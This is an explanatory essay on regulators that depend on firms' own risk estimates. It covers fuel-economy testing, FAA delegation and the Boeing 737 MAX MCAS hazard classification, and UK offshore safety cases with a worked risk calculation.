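# Regulators that rely on the regulated firm's own risk estimates

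## Why regulators use the firm's own estimates, and how the numbers can go wrong

Regulators of dangerous or complex industries often rely on risk estimates that the regulated firm supplies. A risk estimate is a probability, frequency, severity class or measured quantity that a regulator uses to decide whether an activity may go ahead. For example, an aircraft maker classifies how serious a failure would be, an oil company calculates how often a platform might catch fire, or a bank models its own losses, and a public agency accepts, samples or audits the result. Agencies have practical reasons to work this way, and legislatures have often told them to. The weakness is that the firm producing the estimate usually gains from a favourable one.

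American fuel-economy ratings are a simple example. Carmakers run the tests that produce the miles-per-gallon figure on a new car's window sticker, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) retests about 15% of models (CNN, 2014). In 2012 those retests exposed a discrepancy in cars from Hyundai and Kia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2014 press release, *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*, the companies had overstated fuel economy by one to six miles per gallon, depending on the vehicle. They had sold close to 1.2 million of these cars, which would emit about 4.75 million metric tons more greenhouse gas than the certified figures implied. They had also used those figures to claim tradable emission credits worth an estimated $200 million or more. The companies gave up the credits and paid a $100 million civil penalty.

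Hyundai and Kia were practising self-certification, in which a firm declares, from its own analysis or tests, that it meets a requirement. In delegation, a regulator formally transfers some of its examining or certifying work to a private person or firm. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, drew this distinction when he defended the agency after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed. He told senators in March 2019 that delegation to company staff "is not self-certification", because the FAA keeps oversight (*Senate Hearing 116-353*). The distinction is legally correct, but Elwell also explained that the manufacturer always develops the design data and performs the tests, and that the agency decides whether the manufacturer has shown compliance. When the agency delegates that decision too, employees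 of the same company can both make the case for compliance and judge it.

Firms' estimates reach regulators through five main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who produces the number | Who checks it | What the regulator decides with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff sign for the regulator (aircraft) | The manufacturer's engineers, some of whom act for the agency | Agency engineers, on the items the agency keeps for itself and on a sample of the rest | Whether to certify the design |
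| The operator writes the risk calculation (offshore platforms, chemical plants, banks) | The operator's analysts, or consultants it hires | Inspectors or supervisors who read the document or examine the model | Whether the plant may run, or how much capital the bank must hold |
| The manufacturer runs the test (cars, medicines) | The manufacturer's laboratory or test team | Agency staff, who review the data and may retest a sample | Whether the product may go on sale and what its label may claim |
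| The firm pays an outside assessor (credit ratings, product safety) | A rating agency, laboratory or certifier under contract to the firm | Accreditation bodies and, now and then, the agency | Whether the product complies, or how much capital the holder of a rated asset needs |
| The regulator audits the firm's management system (airlines, pipelines, railways) | The firm's safety staff, who find and rank its hazards | Inspectors, who look at the procedures more than at the hazards | Whether to accept the system or order corrections |

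Real regimes mix these. Le Coze and Journé's 2024 essay collection, *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors*, includes an account of hazardous plants in France. The operator of a plant must submit a safety case, which argues with evidence that the installation is safe enough to operate. Most companies hire consultants to write it. A government inspector who doubts the safety case can demand a second opinion from another expert, but the operating company selects and contracts that expert too.

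### The reasons for relying on the firm

Regulated firms know things that regulators need and cannot easily find out, a problem called information asymmetry. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) argues that firms are often the best source on the risks of their products, the cost of reducing those risks and the feasibility of alternatives. One of its examples is the Firestone tyre blowouts. Before the US road-safety agency could write a rule, it had to learn how far heat, underinflation, the design and manufacture of the tyres, or the vehicles themselves had caused the treads to separate. Companies hold much of this kind of knowledge, but they readily share what makes them look good and have reason to withhold the rest. The paper treats an industry's silence as a collective-action problem, which a regulator can sometimes overcome by giving a single firm a reason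 to talk.

Another reason is the money and staff that regulators would need. Elwell told Congress that the FAA would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do the delegated work itself, according to AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019). The agency was defending itself against criticism when it gave that estimate, which assumes that government engineers would do everything. Checking a larger share of the manufacturers' work would cost less. But the industry is large. The Transportation Department's inspector general told the same Senate hearing that the US has some 230,000 aircraft and 1,600 approved manufacturers. Van Doren (2019), of the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the economic case for delegation in *Does self-regulation sufficiently protect consumers?* He writes that second-guessing every design decision would be prohibitively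 expensive, and that an agency that attracts scrutiny only after disasters would always demand more safety than the public would pay for. He also acknowledges that delegation reduces the actual effect of regulation as well as its cost, so the public gets something closer to an unregulated market than it realises, while firms escape the scrutiny they would face if everyone knew.

Technology also changes faster than rules do. The classic statement of this problem is the 1972 report of the British committee on safety at work under Lord Robens, reproduced for a parliamentary inquiry in Queensland in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018). The committee counted nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations under nine groups of statutes. The rules for chemical works dated from 1922, before modern petrochemical plants existed, and a 1903 regulation on cutting files by hand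 was still in force. Factory deaths had fallen from 17.5 a year per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, but the committee saw no clear trend during the 1960s and suspected that writing detailed rules had reached the limit of what it could achieve.

The committee's deeper argument was that the primary duty to act lay with those who create the risks and those who work with them, and that a mass of external rules led people to regard safety as the inspector's business. It thought inspectors could not practicably visit hundreds of thousands of workplaces often enough to change this. Ragnar Löfstedt's *Reclaiming health*, a review that UK ministers commissioned in 2011, found no general case for radically altering British law, which still places responsibility primarily on whoever creates the risk. The Robens argument supports making the firm manage the hazard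 and answer for it, but it gives a regulator much less reason to rely on the firm's own estimate of how large the hazard is. A factory owner can be fully responsible for a boiler that somebody else inspects.

The practice is common in many industries. MPR News' *Not just airplanes* (2019) lists railways that certify their own conductors and engineers, offshore operators that certify their own rigs each year, and drug companies that test their own medicines before the Food and Drug Administration reviews the data. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, found that regulated firms contract outside assessors to check imported food, children's products, medical devices, mobile phones and electrical equipment for workplaces. Its report *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012) attributes the growth of such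 programs partly to agencies having to oversee more firms and products without a matching rise in resources. In the late 2000s, France had about 650 chemical and other plants in its highest hazard class, and *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010) explains that each plant's licence depended on its safety case.

### Four ways a reported number departs from the truth

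A firm's own risk estimates can go wrong in four ways, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. People who distrust these regimes tend to think of lying, which does happen but is only one of the four.

Honest optimism is the hardest error to detect, because the people who report the number believe it. Etienne cites research on near misses (accidents that almost happened) in which staff concluded that the system was safe because the last safeguard had held. An engineer who reasons this way will lower a risk estimate when the evidence calls for raising it. Fines don't help, because nobody is choosing to mislead. A second estimate from someone with no stake in the design can help, as can a record comparing the firm's past predictions with what later happened.

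A firm can also skew its estimates by choosing among assumptions that the rules permit. For example, if a test procedure allows a range of temperatures, a carmaker can test only at those where its cars roll farthest. Each result is genuine, but the average makes the cars look better than they are. Since nobody broke a rule, there is nothing to prosecute, and the regulator has to change the rule by specifying the assumption or requiring results across the whole range. Banks have an even stronger incentive to choose favorable assumptions, because a model that shows less risk lets a bank hold less capital.

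Selection means that the firm runs honest tests, or keeps honest records, but passes on only some of them. Before the 2005 disaster at BP's refinery in Texas City, the site had seen eight similar incidents. Three went unreported, according to the official investigation that Etienne cites, and only two led to an inquiry. To counter selection, the regulator needs the complete record or the power to choose what to test; tighter assumptions would not have helped at Texas City. Simply requiring firms to disclose seems to achieve little. Two reviews of the British accident-reporting system found that employers under-reported most kinds of event other than deaths. When the EPA offered incentives to companies that reported their own violations, most of the violations they reported were minor. Many dangerous events make no noise or smoke that an outsider could notice, so a regulator that receives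 no reports cannot tell whether a plant is safe or is failing to report incidents.

Falsification means inventing or rigging the number itself. US authorities revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected laboratory tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. To deal with falsification, regulators need measurements that the firm cannot anticipate, protection for insiders who talk, and punishment severe enough to outweigh the gain. Better guidance on test procedure would not solve the problem. Criminal law fits falsification much better than it fits the other cases. The Robens report, which Payne reproduced, recommended prosecution only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, partly because preparing cases took up inspectors' time and seldom fixed ordinary bad conditions quickly.

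A firm under-reports when it knowingly reports a lower risk than the evidence available to it supports, whether through permitted choices, selection or falsification. An honestly optimistic firm also reports too low a figure but believes it, and outsiders can find it very hard to tell the two apart. WardsAuto's *Hyundai/Kia to Pay $360 Million Penalty for 2012 MPG, Emissions Restatements* reports two explanations for the companies' wrong fuel-economy figures. The EPA alleged that the companies had tested in a favourable temperature range, prepared the tyres for the best result, used good runs instead of averages and in some cases relied on runs with a tailwind. Hyundai blamed a "data-processing error" and a misreading of the rule on coastdown tests, in which a car rolls freely so that engineers can measure its resistance. Either explanation leads to the same wrong figure on the window sticker.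 The settlement left the question of intent open, so it made sense for the remedies to be broad: the companies agreed to reorganise the certification group, revise the test protocols, manage test data better, train the staff and audit two further model years.

### Delegation, dependence and capture

Critics often call a regulator captured when it relies on the firm's numbers. They are sometimes right, but the charge conflates three conditions that can occur separately.

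When a legislature delegates by law, it does so openly. According to *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*, American aviation has used delegation since the 1920s, and Congress has continually expanded it since creating the FAA in 1958. By 2019, 79 organisations held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit inside a company makes certification findings on the agency's behalf. Supervision is the weak point of lawful delegation. The inspector general told the U.S. Senate hearing that, in the period his office had reviewed, the FAA oversaw only 4% of the personnel who did certification work for it at suppliers.

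A regulator whose staff lack the expertise or access to form an independent view depends on the firm, even if no statute requires it to and the law gives it full power to reject the firm's estimates. It can depend on outsiders in the same way. Julia Black, in her chapter of Le Coze and Journé's collection, describes how financial regulators had written credit ratings into the rules on bank capital while nobody regulated the rating agencies or their models. The 2008 crisis revealed how heavily regulators had relied on them. Repealing a delegation does little to fix this kind of weakness, because the regulator still lacks the engineers or analysts it needs.

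A captured regulator serves the industry's interest instead of the public's. This can happen even where government inspectors do all the work themselves. The same inspector general described an FAA inspector who had formed a personal relationship with the head of American Airlines' flight test programme, appeared to favour the airline when safety concerns came up, and worked with it to suppress further complaints. More staff and better models would not have fixed that. On a larger scale, a commonly suspected cause is the "revolving door", in which officials expect to take jobs in the industry they oversee. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, raised it in a report by the US public radio network NPR, carried by MPR News.

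The remedies also conflict. An agency that wants to depend less on firms will hire people who understand the technology, but many of them will have worked for those firms or hope to. If the agency keeps its distance instead, it misses conversations it could have learned from. Coglianese and colleagues argue that selective capture by an individual firm can serve the public if the firm gives up information that leads to better rules. This is risky because the regulator has to judge the value of information it could not have obtained alone. In another chapter of the Le Coze and Journé volume, Martin Lodge and Christopher Hood review thirty years of risk-regulation research at the London School of Economics. They describe the tension between independence and access to information as a standing dilemma and do not expect the next thirty years to resolve it.

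## Company employees who certify for the regulator: aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The American system for certifying aircraft favours access over independence, because the people who act for the regulator are employed by the manufacturer. Federal law lets the FAA delegate any matter related to issuing a certificate, including examination, testing and inspection, to a qualified private person. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA delegates this power to a whole unit of the company. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people in 2019, including the engineering unit members, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets a requirement.

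Certification starts with a negotiation over which rules apply. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. The company then writes certification plans setting out how it will prove compliance. The FAA decides which plans and findings to retain for its own engineers and which to delegate. Unit members sign off the delegated items, while a local FAA office, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, rules on the retained ones and audits the unit.

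After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how certification by company employees had worked for the MAX's flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA office had 45 people, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new engineers with little certification experience. Some scholars argue that regulators who cannot judge a technology judge the people who build it instead, but an office of this size would have struggled even to judge 1,500 people.

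The FAA at first let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents for the system that later brought down both aircraft, but then delegated those too. The panel did not think other companies commonly approved their own plans.

Unit members also had trouble reaching the FAA, the agency they represented. They had to try to resolve doubts inside the unit first. Boeing's guidelines let them contact the FAA directly only to clarify a documented method of compliance, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The panel saw signs of undue pressure on these engineers, and the FAA office's interviews with them had already led to a formal finding about such pressure.

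### How a hazard class sets the design

Much of an aircraft's safety analysis depends on a decision that engineers make early and in words. They list the ways each function could fail and put each failure in a severity class. The class then determines how rare the failure must be, and so how much redundancy the design needs. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the agency's current guidance on system safety, gives these values:

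| Class | Effect of the failure | Permitted average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About once in 1,000 flight hours or less; no calculation required |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | About once in 100,000 flight hours or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About once in 10 million flight hours or less |
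| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion flight hours or less, and no single failure may cause it |

A fleet that flies ten million hours could therefore have about a hundred failures of a given "major" kind and one of a given "hazardous" kind and still comply, but it should expect no catastrophic ones. From "major" onward, moving a failure up one class makes the target a hundred times stricter.

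Boeing worked under older FAA guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which had only three classes. Its "major" class covered everything between minor and catastrophic. Failures in that class could be as frequent as one in 100,000 flight hours or had to be as rare as one in a billion, depending on their severity. Boeing used the four-class scheme anyway. The international panel found that the company had combined parts of several guidance documents without recording which parts applied.

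The 1988 guidance made the manufacturer responsible for classifying each failure and advised it to get the FAA's agreement early. It also let the manufacturer assume that pilots would respond correctly to a failure if they could overcome it in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. The FAA did not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Once an engineer judged the pilots' task reasonable, the analysis effectively treated their chance of failing at it as zero.

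### How Boeing classed MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

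Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not, and classed this failure as "major" in normal flight. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how Boeing chose that classification. Boeing put pilots in an engineering simulator and moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the investigators it was testing the response to the movement, whatever the cause. It therefore did not simulate the faulty sensor or the other warnings that sensor would trigger.

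The crews of the two aircraft that crashed also faced those warnings. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and killed 189 people, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019 and killed 157, the sensors differed by about 59 degrees and the crew faced similar warnings.

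Boeing's classification rested on four assumptions about pilots. First, they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls. Second, doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. Third, they would immediately relieve the heavy control forces by re-trimming the aircraft or changing how it was flying. Fourth, they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models.

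FAA guidance told test pilots to allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three more before reacting. Manufacturers seem to have turned this testing instruction into a design assumption about how quickly pilots would respond, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move slightly more than one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The panel found no studies that supported the four-second assumption. The three-second delay went back at least to autopilot guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured substantially longer responses, even to events the pilots expected.

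Boeing had its own evidence against the four-second assumption. In a simulator session in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". In that time the stabiliser could move two and a half times as far as it could in four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the test result through at least six internal Boeing documents written between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA. The MAX's former chief project engineer said that he had not known of the test until he prepared for his interview in 2020, and that he had always known a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene.

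Boeing based its faulty estimate on assumptions that the rules permitted and that many of its engineers probably believed. It also failed to give the FAA a result that contradicted them. Whoever left the result out may have attributed it to one pilot's bad day, but the FAA could not judge that for itself.

### The redesign that left the class unchanged

MCAS at first operated only at high speed. In March 2016, after flight tests showed poor handling near a stall, Boeing decided to extend it to low speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and its classification stayed at "major", according to the NTSB. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had last updated the safety assessment for revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. The FAA certified the aircraft with revision E, and the panel could find no documented risk,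 failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C. Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds could not increase the hazard.

Two similar shortcuts hid the failure that occurred. Boeing concluded that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft after each. Its aircraft-level study of sensor failures covered only a combined worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to revise the study when it added MCAS. The study did not cover a false reading from one sensor while both were running, which is what happened on both flights.

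A higher severity class would have forced a different design. If unwanted activation in normal flight had been classed as "hazardous", Boeing would have had to show that it would happen no more than about once in ten million flight hours. That would have been hard to show when one external sensor could trigger MCAS, and designers usually meet such targets by comparing several sensors. If the failure had been classed as "catastrophic", the single-sensor design would have been unacceptable however reliable the sensor was. The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both sensors, activates once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

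Boeing did class unwanted activation as "hazardous" outside the normal range of flight conditions, but its calculation removed most of the effect of that classification. It assumed a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions and multiplied this by the chance that the system would fail. To meet the limit of one in ten million, the system itself then had to fail no more than once in 10,000 flight hours, a weaker requirement than the one in 100,000 for a "major" failure in normal flight. The panel noted that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on handling tests, where it was meant to help choose which cases to fly, and that using it in a safety calculation was not standard in the industry.

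The FAA could not easily notice any of this. It received only a summary of the hazard assessment, while the important assumptions were in Boeing's internal papers. The summary arrived too late for the agency to influence the design, and descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents. Boeing engineers did not regard the system as new, partly because a military tanker already carried a version of it. MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual during certification, so the FAA board that set training requirements did not fully know what the system did.

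### The FAA's own estimate after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions on false sensor readings and runaway stabilisers to the flight manual. It then estimated the remaining risk itself, in a calculation dated 3 December 2018. The FAA assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation. Even with the new instructions, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if nobody fixed the software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published the figures, reports that they covered an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, which works out to roughly one fatal crash every two years.

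An FAA review board in Seattle saw the analysis on 11 December. The agency kept the MAX in service because it expected Boeing to have a software fix ready by July 2019 and trusted pilots to cope until then. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later. The FAA's top safety official, Ali Bahrami, told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. The agency declined to say who else had known of it.

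The decision looks less reckless if one takes the estimate at face value. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is about one for every 9,600 years of aircraft service. A fleet of fewer than 400 flying from December to July would accumulate a little over 200 years of service, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be around 2%. The chance would be somewhat higher if the estimate was based on a fleet that grew gradually. An official might accept such odds for a few months, though the committee plainly thinks nobody should have.

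But the one-in-100 assumption was very hard to defend. The NTSB describes three flights on which a false sensor reading set off MCAS: the two that crashed, and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, whose crew switched off the electric trim and landed. When the FAA made its calculation, it knew of one of the crashes and the landing. Three flights are too few to measure a rate, and there may have been others that nobody reported, but two crashes in three flights would be very unlikely if 99 pilots in 100 responded correctly. None of the three crews responded as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed.

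Government staff, not Boeing, produced this estimate after a fatal accident. They had no aircraft to sell, yet they still assumed that pilots would nearly always save the aircraft. Committee staff asked Bahrami whether the reliance on a single sensor and the unassessed redesign had raised serious red flags for him. He said they had not, because the flight deck's design philosophy was based on pilots intervening.

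### Was delegation to blame?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Its report, which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient and attributed this failure to regulatory capture. The committee was especially troubled that both Boeing and the FAA had reviewed the certification after the Lion Air crash and found that it complied with the rules. It argued that the regulatory system was defective if two aircraft of a compliant design could crash within five months.

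Most aviation authorities delegate, and the international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety when the regulator is adequately engaged. The FAA was not adequately engaged on the MAX, and it knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were sufficient. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

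A special committee appointed by the US Transportation Secretary defended the system more strongly. It reported in January 2020 that delegation was an appropriate and effective tool, and warned that radical change could damage the collaboration and expertise behind the country's safety record. That record was excellent. The international panel's chairman noted that one airline passenger had died in a US accident in more than ten years. But a good record across all aircraft is weak evidence that the system will catch a rare, novel hazard in one of them, and the same system had approved MCAS.

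The panel's position fits the evidence best, with one reservation. An FAA specialist who saw the whole of MCAS in 2016 would probably have asked why it relied on one sensor, but the agency might not have raised the hazard class. The FAA's own guidance supplied the assumptions about pilots, and its analysts used a similar one even after 189 people had died. Government engineers who did all of Boeing's certification work under the same guidance might well have accepted "major" too. Getting a different answer required a simulator test, which Boeing could have run or the FAA could have demanded. The test had to present ordinary airline crews with a false sensor reading and all its warnings, and the hazard then had to be classified by what those crews did.

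### What the reforms changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020 and addresses several of the MAX's specific failures. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. The FAA must itself check a safety assessment's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating the assessment's review. It must also approve new ODA unit members individually, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties.

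The rule on human behaviour comes closest to addressing the cause of the wrong hazard class, because it takes judgements about that behaviour away from the company. How much it helps depends on whether the FAA has the specialists to make them, and the international panel had found very few human-factors experts on the agency's certification staff. The FAA has also tightened its technical guidance. The 1988 version let a manufacturer take full credit for correct pilot action. The FAA now expects manufacturers to consider the mistakes that crews could reasonably make after a failure, and to do verification work if their case for compliance depends on what the crew does.

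The act also required an outside panel to review Boeing's ODA, and in February 2024 the panel delivered 53 recommendations. It found that Boeing had reorganised the unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with its members. Managers could still retaliate, however, through pay and through the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first. Boeing still paid the engineers who certified for the government, which is hard to avoid in any system of this kind. The panel also found a disconnect between senior management and other employees over safety culture.

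By then attention had shifted from design to manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, because the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. That October, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective.

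The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and it is the last step before delivery. So the FAA itself certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft, which Boeing delivered in 2023, but it did not discover that the bolts were missing. By the final inspection, the cabin wall covered the place where they belonged.

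In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternating weeks. On 17 July the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing would resume issuing all of the certificates from 20 July, citing eight months of "comparable production quality findings" under both arrangements.

Alternating weeks are a sensible way to compare signers. The factory, workforce and aircraft stay much the same while the signer changes, so a large difference in the findings would have been informative. But the announcement omits the numbers, what counted as a finding, how close the results had to be, and who made the findings. If each week's signer recorded the faults, similar totals suggest that Boeing's staff looked about as hard as the government's. If FAA inspectors counted the faults in both kinds of week, similar totals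 show only that the factory's output was steady. Boeing's employees also knew which weeks were theirs and what the company stood to regain. And a fault as rare as a missing set of bolts could easily fail to appear in eight months under either signer.

Even a perfect result from the alternating weeks would concern only the final check on finished aircraft. That check compares an aircraft with its approved design, which for the MAX included MCAS, so an inspector in 2018 would have had to pass a correctly built MAX. The results therefore can't be used to judge whether unit members classify hazards correctly. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025, four months before the alternating weeks began. The agency could run a similar trial of design work, in which FAA engineers and Boeing's unit members classified the same set of failures before seeing each other's answers,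 and publish how often they disagreed.

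## Risk calculations written by the operator: UK offshore safety cases

Oil and gas companies in British waters write the safety argument for each installation themselves, including a calculation of how many people it is likely to kill, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. This arrangement resulted from the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992) reports that hydrocarbon leaked and ignited on the North Sea platform, killing 165 workers and two rescuers. Many of the workers died from smoke in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for helicopters.

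The Department of Energy had inspected the platform regularly, and the authorities had successfully prosecuted its operator, Occidental, over some of the deficiencies. But Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought the regulatory system paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. As the energy secretary summarised the remedy in Cullen's report, the operator would keep primary responsibility and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would continuously review (Hansard, 1990).

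Cullen also wanted a different regulator. The energy department oversaw both oil production and safety, and Energy Voice notes that some people considered this a conflict of interest. In 1980 most members of an official committee under J.H. Burgoyne had favoured leaving safety with the department, and Cullen disagreed only "on balance", as an MP stressed in a December debate reported in Hansard (1990). Responsibility for safety went to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already supervised large industrial plants onshore. The government immediately accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, according to Barrell (1992).

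### What the regulator accepts

The first regulations, from 1992, required a safety case for every installation. Each case had to show that the operator could manage safety adequately and had reduced the risk of major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level. Operators submitted 216 cases for existing installations by the November 1993 deadline, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted case.

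Parliament has replaced the regulations twice. The 2005 version ended routine resubmission every three years and required operators to review their own cases thoroughly at least every five years. It also replaced the safety case for a new design with a shorter, earlier notification, because some design cases had reached HSE too late to affect the project. The 2015 version implemented a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout in American waters, and it extended the regulations to cover major environmental accidents.

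HSE "accepts" a safety case rather than "approves" it. Acceptance means that the arrangements in the document are likely to meet the law if the operator carries them out as described. If HSE approved the installation itself, an operator could argue after an accident that the state had agreed it was safe. The wording keeps responsibility with the company, but not all offshore workers understood it. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers for HSE, more than one in five believed that HSE wrote the safety cases, and 72% said the rule that every installation must have an accepted case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks.

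By March 1995, HSE's assessors had sent operators 588 formal notes raising issues that would or might prevent acceptance of their safety cases. In a sample of cases, about 40% of the notes concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment. One drilling rig's owner had to redo much of its risk calculation because of "fundamental flaws". Another withdrew its case, and stopped offering the rig in Britain, after failing to show that the risks were tolerable. But only about 10% of the sampled notes led to a tangible safety improvement, such as new equipment. The rest improved the document, through a clearer explanation or more information.

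### From a gas leak to a number of deaths

The central calculation in a safety case is the quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which multiplies the frequency of an event by the probability of each possible outcome and the number of deaths that outcome would cause. Mansfield (1992) describes its main purpose offshore as testing whether people can shelter from an accident and then get away. This emphasis reflects how people died on Piper Alpha. The shelter is a temporary refuge, usually the accommodation block, which has to keep out fire and smoke long enough for an evacuation.

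An analyst first estimates how often gas will leak, usually from historical failure rates for valves, flanges and pipes, and then the chance that the gas ignites. The analyst next estimates how often a fire would escalate, meaning that it spreads to other equipment before the crew can isolate it, and how often the refuge would fail before everyone had left. Finally, the analyst estimates how many people each outcome would kill.

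The calculation produces two main results. Potential loss of life is the average number of deaths a year on the whole installation, so a value of 0.1 means one death every ten years on average. Individual risk is one person's chance of being killed in a year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the upper limit of tolerable individual risk at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. HSE regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

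The following example uses invented numbers. A platform has 100 people on board at a time and two alternating crews, so 200 people share the risk. Two analysts agree on everything except the chance of ignition and the chance that the refuge fails. They could easily differ on both if they used different ignition records and evacuation times.

| Step | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
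| Large gas leaks per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a leak ignites | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths per year near the fire (2 per ignited leak) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Chance that an ignited leak escalates | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the refuge then fails | 20% | 50% |
| Deaths per year in the refuge (50 per failure) | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Potential loss of life from gas fires, per year | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Individual risk from gas fires (divided by 200) | 0.00025 | 0.00095 |
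| Individual risk from everything else, such as helicopter crashes and falls | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Total individual risk per year | 0.00055, or about 1 in 1,800 | 0.00125, or 1 in 800 |

The first analyst's platform is within the limit and the second's is over it. Neither change alone would have put the risk over the limit, since doubling the chance of ignition brings the individual risk to 0.0008 and raising the refuge's chance of failure brings it to just under 0.0008. An assessor who examined each assumption separately could find both of the first analyst's choices reasonable and never learn that the platform's legality depended on the two together. The average also hides differences between workers, since an operator who spends each shift beside the gas compressors runs a higher risk than a cook.

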